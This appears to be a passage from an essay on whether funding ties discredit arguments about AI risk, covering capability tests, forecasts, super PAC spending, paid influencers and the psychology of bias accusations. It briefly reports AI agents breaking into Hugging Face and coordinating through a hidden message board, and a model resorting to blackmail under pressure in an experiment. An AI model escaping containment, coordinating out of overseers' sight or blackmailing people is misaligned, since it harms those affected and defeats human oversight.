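Funders have least influence over the outcome of an experiment that other people can repeat. Dawn Song, a computer scientist who commented in support of the July statement, wrote that the best AI agents can now find real software flaws and exploit them, and pointed to two tests of this ability, CyberGym and ExploitGym. If a foundation had paid her to exaggerate, a sceptic with access to the same models could run the tests and find out. This works only while the models are available, and companies sometimes withdraw old ones, but it is about as close as the subject gets to C. S. Lewis's example of a bank balance, which a doubter can check by doing the sums.

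Funding can still affect which experiments researchers run. An agent that finds a flaw can also help somebody fix it, but repeating Song's tests can't establish whether donors neglected to fund tests of that help. The setup also matters, as Nirit Weiss-Blatt argued about Anthropic's blackmail experiment. If researchers put a model under heavy pressure, repeating the experiment will show that the model gives in under that pressure, but not how often it faces such pressure in ordinary use.

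Companies' own disclosures are harder to check. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its work on frontier models after its agents broke into Hugging Face. An outsider can't reproduce that incident. But the admission was embarrassing, the pause set OpenAI back in a race, and Hugging Face could have contradicted the story. A critic who thinks companies use fear as advertising could reply that a breakout makes the agents sound clever, but it also makes them sound too dangerous for a bank to install.

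Funding becomes relevant when somebody has to explain what happened. TNW reports that the chief scientist of Redwood Research and two researchers from METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and that the agents had coordinated through a hidden message board. Redwood has a grant of about $36.6 million from Coefficient Giving. The grant can't have created the message board, but it might affect whether an investigator describes the agents as scheming or as following a badly written instruction, and most people mainly remember the description. OpenAI also chose whom to invite. METR's refusal of money from AI companies helps, because a mistake that suited Redwood's funder wouldn't necessarily suit METR.

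A disclosure is better evidence that an incident happened than of how often such incidents happen. Companies decide what to publish and when, as Anthropic did with its Friday evening post about government websites. If one company reports five incidents and another reports none, the second may be safer or may just disclose less.

Forecasts are the most exposed to funders' influence, because nobody can check them until it's too late to be useful. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 in which experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that, by the end of 2050, AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median estimate was 62 percent among experts and 70 percent among superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of predicting other things.

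Open Philanthropy has funded the institute, which is a reason to look at the survey's questions. The question behind the 62 percent figure sets a low bar of 50 deaths, which a bad bus crash can cause. A reader who skims the headline about major risks may take the figure as support for a fear of extinction, although a forecaster could be certain that an event of that size will happen and still think extinction impossible. The institute says its next survey will be about the benefits of AI. If a donor had paid only for the survey about harms, the public would have heard nothing about the benefits, even if every forecaster had been honest.

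The comparison between the groups is mildly reassuring, though. If AI experts exaggerated the danger because their careers depended on it, we'd expect them to give a higher figure than superforecasters, who mostly earn their living elsewhere, but they gave a lower one. But some of these experts presumably build AI for a living, which might push their forecasts down.

A full case for AI risk usually needs all these kinds of evidence. Song's tests suggest what agents can do, and the Hugging Face incident suggests that a company can fail to contain them. To get from there to extinction, someone has to judge what more capable systems will do and whether anybody will stop them. Discussing Coxon's warning, Davila Montenegro (2026) argues in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* that evidence that a system could help with a major cyberattack doesn't by itself establish the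 chance that AI kills everyone, and that each step between them needs its own argument. The conclusion depends most on judgment in those later steps, so it would matter most there if money had influenced the people judging.

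## The same argument turned on people who dismiss AI risk

People who think AI won't kill everyone also have to judge what future systems will do, and some of them have a financial stake in the answer. In September 2026, people worried about AI began to point this out, after weeks in which opponents had attacked their motives.

The attacks followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8. His warning drew 173 million views in under three weeks. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct. Dozens of members of Congress called for action.

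Sceptics quickly suggested that somebody had staged the whole thing. Ough quotes Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, calling it a "psy op". The researcher Parker Thayer found it suspiciously convenient that Coxon came forward so close to the release of a radical AI bill. The Trump administration soon joined in. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, describes its efforts to cast effective altruists as the enemy, and Trump posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX". According to Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, critics of the administration called all this a distraction from growing public concern about AI. Opponents of the AI companies similarly call talk of extinction a distraction.

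### Ten thousand posts

For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used AI tools and keyword searches to collect over 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts that promoted the same message. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. Some posters called effective altruism a "doomer cult" or tied AI safety to the "woke left". Others criticised the testing group METR or argued that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. All nine lines of attack existed before Coxon resigned, but each spiked right afterwards.

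Johnston traced much of the activity to accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political operatives. They included Leading the Future, which spends money on elections, the advocacy group Innovation Council Action, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He concluded that "the accusation fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

His evidence shows that people with industry ties pushed the message hard. It can't show how much of the scepticism about AI risk comes from them, because he searched for particular attacks and the accounts that promoted them. Suppose 1,000 accounts dismissed Coxon's warning, and 40 of them had industry ties. If those 40 posted 100 times each and the other 960 posted twice each, 68 percent of the posts would come from accounts with industry ties, even though 96 percent of the accounts had none.

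The timing is weak evidence too. Coxon's resignation was the biggest AI story in months, so people who disagreed with him would have posted about it without encouragement. Thayer made a similar mistake about the AI bill. Lawmakers were constantly proposing AI bills that year, so a warning was likely to come out close to one.

Johnston acknowledges some of the gaps: a handful of the commentators had uncertain links to the industry, and others who posted heavily had no known links, including Brian Roemmele, Mike Adams and, on the left, Jim Stewartson. So some people dismiss AI risk without the industry's money, just as some worry about it without the donors' money. The dismissal also predates the industry's money. When Holden Karnofsky first looked into AI risk, hardly any relevant experts accepted the arguments for it, and Leading the Future didn't launch until August 2025.

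Johnston isn't a neutral observer either. He works at the Midas Project, a critic of OpenAI, and according to a June podcast listing from NonZero Newsletter (2026), he discussed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as a "bankroller" of the AI lobby. So he already opposed them before the backlash started. His opposition is a reason to check how he picked the accounts, but it doesn't change who owns them.

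A month later, Wang (2026) made the opposite accusation in a *Stanford Review* article, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*. He alleged that effective altruists had planned a campaign for a government-mandated slowdown, using a network of political committees, philanthropies, research nonprofits and advocacy groups. Both maps of connections could be accurate. People who agree about AI tend to work together and fund each other, so such a map doesn't show that anyone said something they didn't believe.

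Evidence that somebody paid for particular posts would be much stronger. *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published by Model Republic, which also published Johnston's analysis, reports that over 80 influencers on X had probably taken money to share pro-industry articles, including attacks on "AI doomers". Most of the posts didn't mention payment, but one said it was an advertisement and named Build American AI, a nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future. The other payments are partly guesswork, but if they happened, the posts are no evidence of what the influencers think.

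### Money on both sides of the midterms

Much of the political money went through two networks of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and *Public First* list what each network spent on races in 2026. Two 2026 Axios articles, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, report what each side said it had raised.

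| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, with one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Biggest known backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), Greg and Anna Brockman ($25 million together) | Anthropic ($20 million), Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Money it said it had raised | More than $140 million by April | More than $80 million by June |
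| Spending on races | $37.3 million | $23.3 million |
| Most expensive race | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $13.2 million for Alex Bores |

The official filings cover only part of this money. Leading the Future (2026) told the Federal Election Commission that its main committee received $25.2 million in the first quarter, spent $13.4 million and had $51.1 million left. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows that Public First's main committee had raised $4.91 million by the end of September, about 64 percent of it from Anthropic's staff. Each network also has a nonprofit arm that doesn't have to name its donors. Anthropic voluntarily disclosed its $20 million gift to Public First's nonprofit, and Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that the company barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections.

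It is hard even to say which side spent more. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) puts the safety side's spending at $48 million by mid-October. That is more than Leading the Future spent on races, but it includes other groups and individual donors as well as Public First. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups. That total measures the industry's interest in politics, but it adds Anthropic's money to Andreessen's although they were backing opposing policies, so it can't show that "AI money" supports either alarm or reassurance.

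The money achieved less than either side's critics feared. By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores, the New York assemblyman. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future had helped to defeat Bores, but the winner was not an opponent of regulation. In November it also lost the South Carolina Senate race, the competitive race on which it had spent the most.

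The advertisements show how closely a paid message can follow the payer's needs. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. In Utah, Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised a candidate because he "fought back against MAGA". An ad in Texas called a Republican a "MAGA warrior", and there is little reason to treat either ad as evidence about MAGA.

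### Why the two discounts don't simply cancel

If both sides are paid, the effects of the money cancel out only in a special case. Suppose Joan's sister Ruth again thinks there is a 20 percent chance that companies won't be able to control AI much more capable than people. A researcher on a safety grant tells her that they won't be able to, and a commentator with industry money tells her that they will. She thinks each of them would be right 80 percent of the time if money didn't influence them.

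If the money is equally likely to have fixed each answer, the two answers do cancel, and Ruth stays at 20 percent. But suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the grant fixed the researcher's answer and a 90 percent chance that the industry's money fixed the commentator's:

- The researcher would give her answer 90 percent of the time if the claim were true and 60 percent if it were false, so it is still some evidence.
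- The commentator would give his 92 percent of the time if the claim were true and 98 percent if it were false, so it is hardly any evidence.

Ruth's estimate should rise to about 26 percent. If the two chances of capture were swapped, it should fall to about 15 percent.

How tightly each funder controls what people say matters more than the fact that both sides have funders. An influencer who takes money to share a particular article has almost no freedom. A researcher with a five-year grant has considerable freedom, though perhaps less in the year the grant comes up for renewal. Andreessen differs from both because he is the one paying. His $25 million donation suggests that he means what he says about regulation, much as the shares Coxon gave up suggest that Coxon was sincere. But light regulation could also make Andreessen's investments more valuable, so he may recover the money.

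Discounting the people who dismiss AI risk has the same limit as discounting the people who warn about it. If Ruth had stopped worrying because everybody on X seemed to be laughing at Coxon, and then learned that marketers had paid for much of the laughter, she should have gone back to worrying as much as she did before, but no more.

Facts about funding also don't determine whether an argument is sound. For example, some people claim that existing liability law is enough to deal with AI risk. If a company's AI leaks medical records, patients can sue, which gives the company a reason to be careful. This works less well for a disaster that costs more than the company owns, and not at all if nobody is left to sue. That objection is equally strong whether or not the person defending liability law has taken money from Andreessen Horowitz. Some of the criticism of METR may likewise be sound, regardless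 of who posted it.

### When it is fair to call an opponent biased

Nathan Ballantyne examined four ways of arguing that someone who disagrees with you is biased. In one, you conclude that the other person is biased because you think they are wrong. A sceptic might reason that AI is safe, and that since Coxon is clever and well informed but says it isn't, something must have warped his judgment. Ballantyne rejects this argument because it can be used against anyone who disagrees, including people who know far more than the sceptic does. Anyone who used it would never have to change their mind. C. S. Lewis's Bulverism also starts by assuming that the other person is wrong.

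You might instead point to evidence so strong that only bias could explain why someone rejects it. Ballantyne accepts this argument for clever members of the Flat Earth Society, who have seen the photographs from space. Neither side of the AI risk debate has evidence that strong about what AI will do in 2040.

Another approach is to argue first that you aren't biased, then conclude that the other person is, since one of you must be. The philosopher Richard Fumerton has defended something like this about his colleagues because he thinks he has more self-knowledge than many academics, though he admits that it makes him sound like "a bit of a jerk".

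Arguments about funding usually take a fourth form, which names a cause of bias. You could discount the father at the school music contest this way. Ballantyne thinks such an argument can succeed, but the accuser needs good reasons to believe that the cause tends to bias people's judgments on the subject, that it was present in this case, and that nothing counteracted it. She must also have looked properly for anything that might have counteracted it. The cause mustn't apply to her as well, or the argument "will explode in our hands".

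Most accusations on both sides fall short of this. Anyone who says Coxon's friends in the safety movement biased him should also mention the shares he gave up and the three years he spent training models. If the accusation is that a venture capitalist's investments biased him, the accuser should ask whether he was sceptical before he made them. People seldom look for such evidence about an opponent, and Ballantyne argues that the reason is psychological.

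### The bias blind spot

Psychologists call the tendency to see more bias in others than in oneself the bias blind spot. In 2002, Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross asked people, including travellers at an airport, how prone they were to various biases. Those at the airport rated themselves less prone than their fellow travellers. In a follow-up study, people who had rated themselves better than average read a description of that bias and still insisted that their ratings were accurate.

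Ballantyne describes three sources of the blind spot. People judge others by what they do, but look inside themselves to see whether they are biased, and bias usually leaves no trace there. The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke write that human judgments, "even very bad ones", do not smell. The blind spot remains even when people learn what others were thinking. Pronin and Matthew Kugler gave observers detailed reports of other people's thoughts, and the observers believed the reports but still thought themselves less biased than those people.

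People also assume that they see the world as it is, so when a well-informed person disagrees with them, they look for something wrong with that person. In a 2005 study, Glenn Reeder and colleagues asked American and Canadian students about President Bush's decision to invade Iraq. Students who opposed the decision saw self-interest as a stronger influence on it than students who supported it did. The study doesn't show which group was right about his motives.

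The third source is vanity. In a 1977 survey, 94 percent of college teachers said they did above-average work. If "average" means the median, at least 44 in every 100 teachers were wrong.

This doesn't mean that accusations of bias are usually false. The teachers overrated themselves, and a colleague who said so would have been right about many of them. But Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich found that people sometimes expect others to be more biased than they are. An accuser is therefore liable to underestimate her own bias and overestimate the other side's.

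Trying harder to be fair is a poor remedy, because people who try feel that they have succeeded. Psychologists recommend arguing against your own opinion, but they warn that this can make you more convinced of it. Ballantyne concludes that people should often be less sure of their controversial beliefs, since they can't dismiss their opponents as easily as they had hoped.

He mentions an experiment that suggests a better remedy. Early in the twentieth century, the physiologist J. S. Haldane and his colleagues sat in a steel chamber while a pump removed the air. Two of them had planned to stay for an hour at very low pressure, but people outside noticed that they were blue and could hardly stand, and let the air back in. One of the men inside, unaware that anything was wrong with him, wrote an indignant note about the "bastard" who had turned the tap. Opponents in an argument about AI can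 likewise show each other mistakes they couldn't see on their own, provided they are willing to listen.

### Whether debunking arguments defeat themselves

Egeland notes a more radical objection from the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, who argued in 2015 that debunking arguments always defeat themselves. Suppose, for example, someone says that we shouldn't trust any belief that people picked up from those around them. If he picked up that idea from those around him, then by his own rule he shouldn't trust it. The claim that people believe whatever they're paid to believe has the same problem when the speaker earns a living by saying it.

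Egeland's own account suggests the best reply. He holds that each debunking argument says a person formed a belief in a certain way and that this way is defective. Whether the argument succeeds therefore depends on the particular causal story, and it needs no special principle about the origins of beliefs. A critic who says that drug companies' money skews research relies on comparisons of thousands of trials, not on a rule that every belief with a cause is suspect. Her argument would undermine itself only if something similar had skewed her reading of those comparisons.

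The reply works, but it limits what critics can say. Anyone who wants to discount AI safety researchers, or the people who laugh at them, needs evidence about grants, salaries or investments like theirs, because general cynicism about money also applies to the cynic.

### A test for a fair funding objection

Before raising a funding objection, a critic should be able to explain how the money changed what people say or who gets heard. She should also apply the same standard to her own side and name evidence that would make her withdraw the objection.

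The charge that a marketing company paid influencers to share a particular article without mentioning the payment passes the test. A critic who objects to this should object just as strongly if a safety group did the same, and records showing that nobody paid the influencers would refute the charge.

A funding objection to safety researchers can also be fair. Suppose a venture capitalist says that researchers stay worried because foundations drop anyone who stops worrying. He has described a way that funding could affect their beliefs. To be consistent, he should admit that his own employees might find it awkward to become alarmed about the companies he has invested in. A list of researchers who became less worried and kept their grants would be evidence against his claim. Even though the objection is fair, he would still have to show that it's true.

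By contrast, the claim "it's a psy op" fails as it stands, because it doesn't say who did what. It is also hard to answer, because the people behind a real psy op would deny it too. If a critic treats a disclosed grant as proof of influence and the lack of a disclosed grant as proof of a hidden one, no evidence could satisfy him.

An objection that fails the test may still be correct. If someone really did stage Coxon's resignation, it doesn't matter that Musk owns an AI company. Applying the standard to your own side mainly protects against the blind spot. It also helps listeners see whether you would have used that standard if the money had gone the other way.

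Johnston and Thayer could settle part of their dispute with one kind of comparison. Johnston suspects that industry money drove the attacks on Coxon, and Thayer suspects that safety donors' money drove the support for him. They could match accounts by follower count and by how often they posted about AI before September 8, then compare the accounts that have known funding ties with the ones that don't. If both groups took up the same phrases at the same speed, money would be a poor explanation for either campaign.
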